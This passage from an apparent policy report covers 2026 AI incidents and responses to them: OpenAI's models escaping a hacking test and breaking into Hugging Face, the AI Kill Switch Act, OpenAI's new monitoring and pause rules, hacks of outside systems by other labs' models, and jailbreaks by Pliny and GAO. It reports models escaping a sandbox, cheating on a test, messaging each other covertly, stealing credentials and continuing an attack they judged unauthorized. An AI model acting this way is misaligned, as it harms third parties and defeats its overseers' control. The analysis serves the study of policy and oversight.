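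The shutdown also worried American allies. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies, and the administration refused, according to reports that Mowshowitz quotes. Politicians in France and Britain argued that their countries needed AI that the US government could not shut off. Stamos told The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with foreign suppliers and preparing to run open models themselves. He was not a neutral source, since he had organized the letter against the controls, but the precaution makes sense for any business that lost a tool overnight.

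The effect on disclosure is harder to predict. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might keep more models to themselves and become less willing to discuss weaknesses with the government, Ma reports. Anthropic had been unusually open about Mythos's dangers, and officials later used its warnings against it, so other companies could reasonably decide to say less.

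Anthropic has not obviously become more secretive. When Fable returned, the company opened a program for outside researchers to submit possible hacking jailbreaks, and in September it disclosed biological research that its safeguards had largely failed to stop. But its behavior doesn't show what other companies are withholding, and Anthropic had promised to keep sharing such information as part of the settlement.

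Amazon reported its finding privately to Anthropic, as coordinated disclosure recommends, but Amazon's chief executive told the government within days, before the two companies had agreed on how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks itself, so a private report to the company can now reach the government quickly even if the researcher never contacts an official.

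## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On July 16, 2026, two weeks after Claude Fable 5 became publicly available again, the company announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers, but it did not yet know who was responsible. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the break-in during a hacking test.

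The break-in was an accident in testing, not misuse by a person. OpenAI had asked the models to attack practice software, but nobody directed them to attack Hugging Face.

### The test and what the models reached

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI runs such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. For this one, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking, because they would have hidden part of the models' ability. The models had to work in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct access to the internet.

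OpenAI's models got out of the test environment and searched for the answers to the test, which they guessed Hugging Face might store. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never planned to release. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in unauthorized messages to one another. Most of the agents had already obtained the required answer by cheating. Many continued the attack because they wrongly believed the test would also check how they had found the answer, so the break-in did not improve their scores. In its written reasoning, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but kept working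 toward its goal. Some other agents refused to take part.

Between July 11 and July 13, the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. OpenAI reported that they also obtained passwords and other credentials, a limited amount of internal data, and four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign that OpenAI's models had tampered with the models and datasets Hugging Face offers to the public. According to OpenAI (2026), its models also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

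OpenAI's models took production credentials from Hugging Face before its defenders stopped them. The British tests of Mythos could not provide evidence about attacks on defended networks, because nobody was defending their simulated ones. A single break-in does not show how often such attacks succeed, and OpenAI says the models also made various attempts that failed.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when its monitoring software, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged it. The company reported it to the police. Its staff then tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, and ran it on their own computers. This supports Katie Moussouris's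 complaint, made during the Fable dispute, that such safeguards also obstruct defenders. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

OpenAI's July statement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Its August technical report gives a less flattering sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 13 | The main break-in at Hugging Face ends |
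| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing the source |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the models' files, and the two companies connect the incidents |
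| July 21 | OpenAI announces its involvement |

OpenAI's staff discovered what the models were doing inside OpenAI only after Hugging Face had published about the break-in. They connected that activity to the break-in partly because Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the unauthorized message system, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. An alert on June 27 led responders to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken over a piece of internal software. They rebuilt the software, and hacking tests resumed two days later.

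OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved the system using what it learned from this incident, so detecting the same incident in hindsight is an easier test. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and in June they let the test continue.

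Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that other AI executives were demanding more detail, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions. OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, the same day as an independent assessment by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still found gaps in what the company had disclosed. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early warnings, which is probably the most important question about the incident.

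### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Their press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), cited the break-in and the withdrawal of Fable 5, for which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". But the draft on Lieu's website is stamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face's first announcement. As Kingdon would expect, the break-in gave the sponsors a timely argument for a bill they had already drafted.

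The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to restrict, suspend or shut down an AI system. The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. They would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include a system interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors or pursuing goals its developer did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage.

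A company that broke the law could face penalties of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, which include the duty to obey a shutdown order. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order but would have to comply in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

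The bill leaves much of the detail to CISA. Within 90 days, the agency would have to write rules requiring companies to report covered incidents and to maintain the ability to shut their systems down. It would have to consider a graduated approach, with milder steps such as slowing a system or disabling one of its abilities. Within 180 days, it would publish voluntary standards for carrying out a shutdown. Each year, CISA would also revise which companies and systems the law covers. At first, the law would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies that offer them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

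This law probably would not have applied to the break-in. Its definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The department could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's servers were not, and that GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial model. CISA could extend the law to unreleased models by changing the law's definitions of covered companies and systems. But the bill does not let the agency change the definition of an incident, so Congress would have to remove the exclusion for testing.

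A legal duty to maintain an off switch is also poorly suited to OpenAI's main failures, which were weak isolation, missing monitoring and a slow response to warnings. On June 27, its staff considered stopping the test but decided against it, and they did not understand what had happened until a week after the break-in ended. An off-switch duty would not have changed either. It might have sped up the cleanup, since OpenAI did not stop all training and use of the main model until July 25, and found another version from the same family to shut down on July 29. Rules on isolation, monitoring and when staff must stop a test would have addressed the causes more directly. Lieu is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which may address them better.

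Supporters argue that nobody should have to take it on trust that companies can stop their own systems. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, noted that no law guarantees they can. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that customers will give more important work to systems that developers can control. The sponsors also cited a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. As the sponsors describe it, the poll was about companies having an off switch, so it provides little evidence about whether voters want the government to decide when to use it.

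That second power is harder to defend. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the concern that businesses could suddenly lose a model they depend on. The bill partly answers this by requiring any order to be proportionate and CISA to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure. A more serious objection is that the department that issues an order also decides the first appeal, while the system stays off. A hasty official could use this power as abruptly as the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable. But a shutdown that waited for an appeal would be useless in a real emergency. The bill's written criteria, required report to Congress and right to go to court would also give companies more protection than Anthropic had in June.

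In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected caucus chair on November 18, wanted Congress to pass it before the new Congress began in January. Otherwise, he would have to reintroduce it.

### OpenAI's pauses and new rules

OpenAI acted faster than Congress, but only some of its changes were responses to the July break-in.

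| Change | When | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down the hacking test, cut network access and locked away the research model | July 20 to 29 | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Paused some training of models meant for release | Announced August 18 | The break-in and the hacking ability of Astra, an upcoming model |
| Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and a 30-minute rule for serious alerts | Announced August 26 | The break-in and Astra |
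| Paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | September; ended October 1 | A separate escape on September 20 |
| Guidelines for safety cases | September 28 | Published after the second escape, but the idea was already in use |
| Training without live internet access, and a central halt system | Described November 18 | Probably both escapes, but more directly the second |

The August pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked the pause to the July escape. OpenAI said it also tightened its controls because early tests of Astra could not rule out hacking ability in the company's most serious category. It said Astra had no part in the break-in, so the company might have slowed down in August even if the models had stayed in their sandbox, though probably not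 by as much. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems and moved staff to security and safety work. By August 26, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

The rules announced that day matched the July failures more closely. OpenAI began to require monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. If the monitors had rated the June alert as severe, the responders who let the test run would have needed a good reason under that rule not to stop it.

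The next escape tested the new arrangements less than four weeks later. On September 20, an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant to limit it to a stored copy of the web. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. In July, OpenAI had needed more than a week to link its models to the break-in at Hugging Face. The monitoring had clearly improved, although an agent reaching a chatbot is much easier to recognize than a break-in spread across several companies.

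But the isolation had failed again. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed too. OpenAI stopped the affected run. It then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own system to look for more gaps. The public could still use ChatGPT throughout.

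OpenAI already had a safety case for the September run. A safety case, used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". It also assumed that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong but the second held, which is a good argument for using several independent safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the escape, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. It called full safety cases a goal the company was still working toward.

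By November, frontier training ran without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A central system could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and OpenAI's strongest models continually tested the barriers around its training. A 2026 article in 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, adds that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI built its own kill switch for research models that Lieu's bill would mostly leave out, but it adopted these rules voluntarily and could weaken or abandon them without anyone's approval.

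### Disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google

Other companies soon disclosed similar accidents. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic searched the records of more than 141,000 hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems. An outside testing partner had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. The models scanned public addresses and reached real servers, and one uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. Two of the affected companies had not noticed until Anthropic told them.

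Anthropic made its first disclosure on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's, and had disclosed a fourth case by September 9. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it said the models' instructions had described the setting as a simulation, but it still judged their behavior misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, CNN reported. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

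Unlike most of the other cases, Anthropic's review gives both the number of incidents and the number of tests. It found three incidents in 141,000 tests, or about one in 47,000. In most of those tests the isolation presumably worked, so the models had no chance to reach anyone. The low rate therefore does not show that a model with an open connection will almost always behave well. The share of wrongly connected tests in which a model attacked a real system would be more useful. Victims' reports alone would undercount such accidents, since the two companies noticed nothing.

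OpenAI had little choice about disclosing its part in the July break-in, since Hugging Face had already published an account, gone to the police and found traces that led back to OpenAI. Anthropic had more choice, because nobody outside the company had connected its models to the incidents. OpenAI's announcement probably made disclosure easier for Anthropic, which no longer had to be the first company to admit such an accident and had seen Delangue respond generously. It also made silence riskier, because people were now likely to ask any company that ran similar tests whether the same thing had happened there, and any victims Anthropic warned could go public themselves. The timing suggests that the first disclosure mattered, but it isn't enough to tell these motives apart, and there is even less evidence about Meta's and Google's reasons.

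Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused nonessential training, according to 北京商报. Lieu used the continuing hacks by AI agents in August to argue that Congress should pass his bill that year (article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu). Anthropic's cases happened during structured tests, so the bill's exclusion for testing would probably have kept the government from ordering a shutdown over them too.

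## Why some demonstrations change policy and others do not

Two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, members of Congress introduced a bill, citing the break-in as a reason. Less than three weeks earlier, a security firm had reported that an AI agent had carried out a real extortion attack and left its target with no way to recover the data. Officials did little in response beyond issuing advice. An explanation of why demonstrations change policy has to cover both outcomes, but there are few AI cases. Researchers in other fields have studied many more events, or run experiments in which they controlled what people saw.

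### Mass shootings and gun laws

*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020), by Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin, compares what American state legislatures did in the year after a mass shooting with what they did in other years, from 1989 to 2014. It counts shootings that killed at least four people, leaving out family killings and those connected with gangs, drugs or other crime. State legislators introduced more than 20,000 gun bills and enacted almost 3,200 gun laws in that period, so the researchers had far more data than anyone has for AI.

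Mass shootings caused a tiny fraction of the roughly 30,000 American gun deaths each year, more than half of which were suicides. An earlier version of the paper estimated that a death in a mass shooting had about 66 times as much effect on the number of new bills as another gun death.

Many of the laws that followed mass shootings made guns easier to get. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings* reports that Republican-controlled legislatures introduced 50% more gun bills after a mass shooting than in other years, while Democratic ones introduced 11% more. Republican legislatures also enacted 120% more laws that loosened restrictions in the year after a shooting. Luca and his colleagues suggest that gun rights were more central to Republican identity than gun control was to Democratic identity, so Republicans were better placed to pass the laws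 they wanted after a shooting.

*Sticking to One's Guns* (Yousaf, 2021) found that Republicans lost 1.7 percentage points of the vote in counties where mass shootings occurred. Comparing successful shootings with failed ones gave similar results.

A shocking event can reliably lead to legislation without determining what the legislation does. The pattern of state gun legislation changed once the gun control movement was better organized and better funded. In 2020, states passed 42 laws that tightened gun rules and 14 that loosened them. This fits Birkland's view that an event helps those who have already organized.

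These findings carry over to AI only loosely. Yousaf argues that, after adjusting for population, mass shootings occur largely at random, so counties without one make a fair comparison. AI demonstrations are much less random, because researchers and companies often choose when to publish and whom to tell. Gun policy was also already polarized, while early AI policy had looked bipartisan. Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states for *How new issues become polarized* because it was unclear whether AI policy would stay bipartisan.

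### How quickly people forget statistics

Memory may partly explain the advantage that single events have. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) asked online participants to guess the chance that a randomly chosen review of each of three invented products was positive. Without further information, the sensible guess was 50%. Each participant then saw a statistic about one product, a story about another and nothing about the third.

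A typical statistic was that 4 of 13 sampled reviews were positive. A story described a single review in a few sentences, such as a diner's complaint about stale fish and a rude waiter. Participants had a better chance of winning $30 if they guessed accurately, and they guessed again a day later.

The statistics were slightly more persuasive at first, moving guesses by an average of 20.6 percentage points versus 18.3 for the stories. A day later, the statistics' effect had shrunk to 5.6 points and the stories' to 12.3. The published version, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024), reports that the effect shrank by 73% for statistics and 32% for stories. In the 2022 version, 61% of participants could recall whether they had read a story and whether it was favorable, compared with 27% for a statistic.

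The researchers argue that people confuse statistics in memory because they resemble one another, while the details of a story keep it distinct. The gap grew when they increased the number of products from one to three and then six. People who saw a statistic remembered it better when asked to imagine a typical review.

A legislator might therefore be alarmed to read that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, yet remember only Adam Raine when a bill comes to a vote. But the 985 participants were answering questions about products that did not exist, and the researchers waited only a day. Regulators also keep files and have staff who can look up a figure. Forgetting probably affects public opinion and busy politicians more than it affects an agency drafting a rule.

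False stories may be especially hard to correct. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) found that people were more confident in beliefs they had formed from false stories than in those formed from false numbers, even though the beliefs formed from stories were less accurate. The effect also appeared among people who said the story had not influenced them. Officials who learn that a persuasive demonstration was misleading may therefore be slow to change their minds.

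### Experiments on lawmakers

Lawmakers seem to respond about as well to expert information as to stories. Schiff and Schiff (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, 2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy in late 2021. Some emails contained a story, some contained expert information, and those sent to a control group contained only background on the think tank. They counted how many offices clicked on links or signed up for and attended a webinar.

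LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that emails with stories raised legislators' engagement by 34% compared with control emails, while emails with expert information raised it by 28%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. Both worked better in states with less experience of AI policy. The researchers suggest that stories help legislators get up to speed quickly.

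Clicking on a link takes much less commitment than voting for a bill, and the emails went out a year before ChatGPT made AI a prominent issue. The political scientist Adam Zelizer ran an experiment closer to real decisions, which he describes in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. While working for a caucus in an unnamed Southern legislature, he prepared briefings on 16 real bills. He met about 75 legislators and gave each of them four briefings, chosen at random, to see whether a briefing changed a legislator's position. The Niskanen Center calls his findings "an optimistic account of lawmakers".

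These experiments suggest that politicians can be reached without a shocking example. In both, however, somebody delivered the expert information directly to the legislator. Most aggregate risk evidence sits in databases and long reports, and nobody delivers it that way. Neither experiment compared a vivid demonstration with a measurement of the same danger, so they don't show which would influence a legislator more if they saw both.

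### Demonstrations that drew little response

Most of the cases in the preceding sections are well known because a regulatory or lab response followed. Finding out what made the difference also requires looking at demonstrations that had little effect.

Amazon's researchers and a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator both said they had bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards in its first week. Pliny announced on X that he had "liberated" the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that he posted screenshots on subjects including hacking and explosives, along with what he said were the model's internal instructions.

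Anthropic replied that he had only got the model past its own refusals and had not defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the most serious dangers. It also said that some of the outputs did not come from Fable and that the rest contained general information already in public sources. Anthropic was judging a claim against its own product, and its definition of a true jailbreak was narrow, requiring meaningful help with something dangerous. Amazon's technique might not have met that definition either, yet Anthropic later classed it as a minor jailbreak.

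There is no sign that Pliny's posts about an alleged Claude Fable 5 jailbreak influenced the government's export control order, and officials' accounts point to Amazon instead. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* describes the posts and the order as parts of one controversy, which could suggest that the posts led to the order.

The extortion attack became public on July 3, 2026. The security firm Sysdig named the attacker JadePuffer and called the attack "the first documented case of agentic ransomware" (quoted in Paganini, 2026, *JADEPUFFER*). Ransomware encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. According to *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026), the agent entered through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It stole credentials,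 moved to a production database, encrypted 1,342 configuration items and left a ransom note. When a login failed, it diagnosed the problem in 31 seconds. It never saved the key, so paying the ransom would not have recovered the data.

In Scholes (2026), *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)*, Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel points out that a person still directed the AI agent. That person appeared unskilled, because they provided no bitcoin address for the ransom. The attack was less sophisticated than the headlines implied, but arguably more worrying, since an unskilled criminal got an AI agent to carry out most of it.

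Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, published an advisory on July 6 (*JADEPUFFER Operation Found Using an LLM Agent to Conduct Automated Ransomware Attacks*, 2026). The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre announced plans for a "Cyber Shield" that would use AI agents to defend critical systems. Assured (2026) mentions the announcement alongside JadePuffer but does not call it a response, and four days would have been very little time to plan such a program. On July 20, Mascellino reported a follow-up campaign with software built to destroy AI model files (*JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, 2026).

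At Senator Maggie Hassan's request, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and released the results in November 2026. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that all four chatbots refused at first, but within 12 hours investigators had four plans, two for mass killings and two for attacks on the electrical grid. GAO withheld its methods and did not say which chatbot had produced which plan. One company locked the investigators' account, but only after its chatbot had supplied the information.

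The companies objected that GAO's test, like the MIT pandemic exercise, had no control group using only a search engine. They also said they had improved their safeguards since the test, which took place in May. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the report was ready on October 16 but did not come out until November 18. By then the results were about six months old, which is a long time given how quickly commercial chatbots change.

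GAO's finding was less new than the coverage suggested. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes tests that the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN ran in late 2025, in which eight of ten chatbots would help. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* found that roughly one in three attempts to get harmful content from four chatbots succeeded. That rate reflects attempts by determined testers rather than ordinary users, but GAO's four plans don't provide a rate.

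GAO's test may still change policy. Hassan is in line to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee and plans at least one hearing on AI safety early in 2027. She wants Congress to block the release of models that lack adequate safeguards and to make companies report illegal activity to the police.

After Anthropic reported Chinese espionage in 2025, she and Senator Joni Ernst had also asked the national cyber director whether the hackers had hit American targets and whether the White House knew of similar attacks, according to Cybersecurity Dive. IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* describes a hearing where Anthropic's Logan Graham testified about the espionage. Neither the questions nor the hearing appears to have produced a new rule.

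### The September 2026 warning

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he warned about Anthropic and OpenAI. His warning included no demonstration, but it probably helped prompt the burst of bipartisan proposals in Congress soon afterward. Several of the demonstrations had less immediate political effect.

A warning like Coxon's is testimony, which gives outsiders nothing to test. It may still persuade people because the speaker has seen the work from inside and has given up a job to speak. His timing probably helped too, because lawmakers who heard the warning already had that summer's break-ins by AI models in mind.

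### The cases compared

The table below counts days from when a demonstration became public or, for Amazon's report, from when Jassy told the Treasury secretary. The count starts with the launch of the editing feature for Grok and with OpenAI's announcement for Hugging Face. "None found" means there is no good evidence linking such a step to the demonstration.

| Who showed what to whom | First company change | First official act | Power used | People already harmed | Did the remedy fit? | What remained months later |
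|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu, 2011: virologists told a conference and two journals about new strains | No company involved | Months: request to omit details | Request, then funding conditions | No | Partly | Review policy, until 2025 |
| Jeep, 2015: researchers showed *Wired* a remote hack | 5 days before publication | Same day: recall request | Car-safety law | None known | Yes | Repairs to 98.6% of cars; no binding rule |
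| Heart devices, 2016: MedSec and a short seller told investors about flaws | 137 days | 137 days: FDA notice | Medical device law | None known from hacking | Yes | Patches and a wider recall |
| Toxic molecules and MIT exercise, 2022–23: researchers published AI tests | None found | None found | None | No | No remedy | No rule clearly due to them |
| Paraphrase, 2023–25: Microsoft showed screening firms and officials a gap | Before publication | None found | None | No | Yes | Better software; no general duty to use it |
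| Robocall, 2024: a consultant played voters a fake Biden | Months: carrier's settlement | 18 days: FCC ruling | 1991 robocall law | Yes | Partly | The ruling; fine still unpaid |
| Espionage, 2025: Anthropic told the public about hackers using Claude | None found | Senators' letter and House hearing | None | Yes | No remedy | No new rule found |
| Grok, 2025–26: users posted undressed images on X | 11 days | 7 days: Ofcom's demand for an explanation | Online Safety Act | Yes | Partly | EU ban; British case still open |
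| Tumbler Ridge, 2026: the press revealed OpenAI's silence | 6 days: promises | 4 days: meeting with minister | None; threat of a law | Yes | Partly | New referral wording; bill in committee |
| Mythos, 2026: Anthropic told officials and the public about its hacking ability | Same day: limited release | 56 days: executive order | Presidential order, voluntary terms | None known | Partly | Clearinghouse; secret test framework |
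| Fable, 2026: Amazon told Anthropic and officials about a jailbreak | 1 day: withdrawal | 1 day: export controls | Export law | None known | Controls no, classifier yes | Classifier and Anthropic's promises |
| Fable, 2026: Pliny posted jailbreak claims on X | None found | None found | None | None known | No remedy | Nothing found |
| JadePuffer, 2026: Sysdig told the public about an AI-run attack | None found | 3 days: Thai advisory | Advice only | Yes | Unclear | A follow-up campaign |
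| Hugging Face, 2026: two companies told the public about a break-in | Before OpenAI's announcement | 2 days: bill | None; bill still pending | Yes | OpenAI's rules mostly, bill poorly | OpenAI's rules; bill in committee |
| Biology, 2026: Anthropic told the public about risky research | Account bans before publication | None found | None | None known | Partly | No law found |
| GAO test, 2026: investigators gave Congress four attack plans | Before release, companies say | Hearing planned | None | None known | Too early | Too early |
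| Coxon, 2026: a researcher warned the public, with no demonstration | None found | Within days: bills and letters | None | No | No specific flaw | No law found |

### Testing five explanations

Officials issued a ruling, order, request or demand within three weeks in five of the sixteen demonstrations: the Jeep, the robocall, Grok, Tumbler Ridge and Amazon's report. Neither actual harm nor the harm that officials feared explains much of the difference in speed. Officials acted that quickly in three of the six cases with actual harm and in two of the ten without. If harm made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The worst imaginable outcome was in biology, where the government took months to respond to the bird flu papers and did not clearly respond to the later demonstrations.

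Identifiable victims seem to matter more than the amount of damage. The public could picture the children killed at Tumbler Ridge and the women in Grok's images. By contrast, Anthropic did not name the organizations that hackers had broken into with Claude's help, and news reports described JadePuffer's target simply as a production database. But officials also knew which company to call about Tumbler Ridge and Grok, while they could hardly summon JadePuffer. The Jeep hack and Amazon's report had no victims, yet each involved one company that could change its product. Having someone to give orders to may matter as much as public sympathy for victims.

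Access to decision makers made the clearest difference to the outcomes of the two claims about Fable, which both came within days of the model's launch. Pliny posted publicly on X, and the government did not visibly react. Amazon's chief executive took the company's claim to the Treasury secretary, and export controls followed a day later. The comparison is imperfect because Amazon was also a trusted partner, officials consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings, and Anthropic agreed that the technique worked. Officials take calls from people they already trust, so the effects of credibility and access are hard to separate.

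In two other cases, access to officials did not lead to an order. Microsoft's researchers told officials about the screening gap, and GAO worked at a senator's request. The effect of access depends on what the official has the power to do. A senator can hold a hearing, while the Commerce Department can send a letter that takes effect the same evening.

Existing legal authority best explains the quick responses. NHTSA could already request recalls, the FCC had the robocall law, Ofcom had the Online Safety Act, and the Commerce Department had a power it could interpret broadly. Canada had no such authority after Tumbler Ridge, so its minister could only summon OpenAI and threaten legislation. That bill is still in committee, and the AI Kill Switch Act is also pending.

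However, regulators can be slow to act even when they already have the legal authority. The FDA had authority over St. Jude's devices throughout the 137 days before its notice, while it was still establishing whether the flaws were real. The European Commission already had the Digital Services Act when the Grok images appeared, but has yet to reach a decision.

This reasoning may also be circular, because officials who badly want to act may find a power that nobody else had noticed. Before June 12, few lawyers would have listed export controls among the ready tools for dealing with a jailbreak. A fair test would require listing the available powers before the event. The tool still affects what the response covers. Ofcom could not pursue Grok's standalone app for illegal images, and the Commerce Department shut out citizens of allied countries because the law it chose concerned foreigners.

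Some of the quick responses came amid existing political conflict. NHTSA was already fighting Fiat Chrysler over 23 earlier recalls, and the Trump administration distrusted Anthropic before Amazon called. But the FCC's robocall ruling was unanimous, and there is no sign of an earlier feud between Ottawa and OpenAI. Conflict seems to explain how harsh a response is and what direction it takes better than whether one happens, as the gun research would also suggest. After Mythos, for example, opposition within Trump's circle delayed and softened the executive order but did not stop it.

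AI politics does not yet have two settled camps, so the direction of any policy change is harder to predict than it was for guns. Both parties have sponsored bills to restrict AI, and Trump's allies disagreed about mandatory testing. Opponents of restrictions can also use an alarming event to argue their case, as critics of strict safeguards could after the Hugging Face break-in.

The speed of a response had little to do with how well it suited the flaw. The remedies fitted most clearly in the cases of the Jeep, the heart devices and the screening software. All three involved flaws in ordinary software that a patch could close, and one of those patches took more than four months. The quickest response in an AI case, the export controls on Fable, was the least suited to the flaw it addressed.

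### Limits of the comparison

The table can't show which of the five explanations were necessary or how much each one mattered. It has only 16 demonstrations, while five yes-or-no explanations can combine in 32 ways. The explanations also overlap. The robocall had identifiable victims and a ready legal tool, and Amazon's report had access, a usable legal power and a political feud behind it.

The cases also influenced one another. Mythos made officials nervous about hacking two months before Amazon's report, and OpenAI's disclosure in July made Anthropic's disclosure easier. A demonstration in 2026 reached people who had already seen several others that year, so it may have provoked a reaction more easily than the same event would have in 2023.

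The largest gap in this comparison is the lack of demonstrations that never made the news. Hackers and researchers publish jailbreaks all the time, but the few cases in the table that drew little or no response all received news coverage. If hundreds of similar reports had no effect, the features shared by all five demonstrations that drew quick responses might be just as common among those that failed.

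A better study would list all jailbreak reports, including those that companies received privately, and follow each one for a year. Researchers could then compare reports that reached officials with equally serious ones that did not, much as Yousaf compared successful and failed shootings. They would need access to companies' records and a shared way to judge how serious each report was.

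## Software disclosure rules and how far they fit AI models

Software companies have handled private reports of security flaws for decades, and AI developers have largely borrowed their rules for jailbreaks. The rules assume that the maker can repair a flaw and that the people at risk will want the repair. With AI models, one or both assumptions are often false. AI has also made the rules harder to follow for ordinary software, as the maintainers of the programming language PHP found in October 2026.

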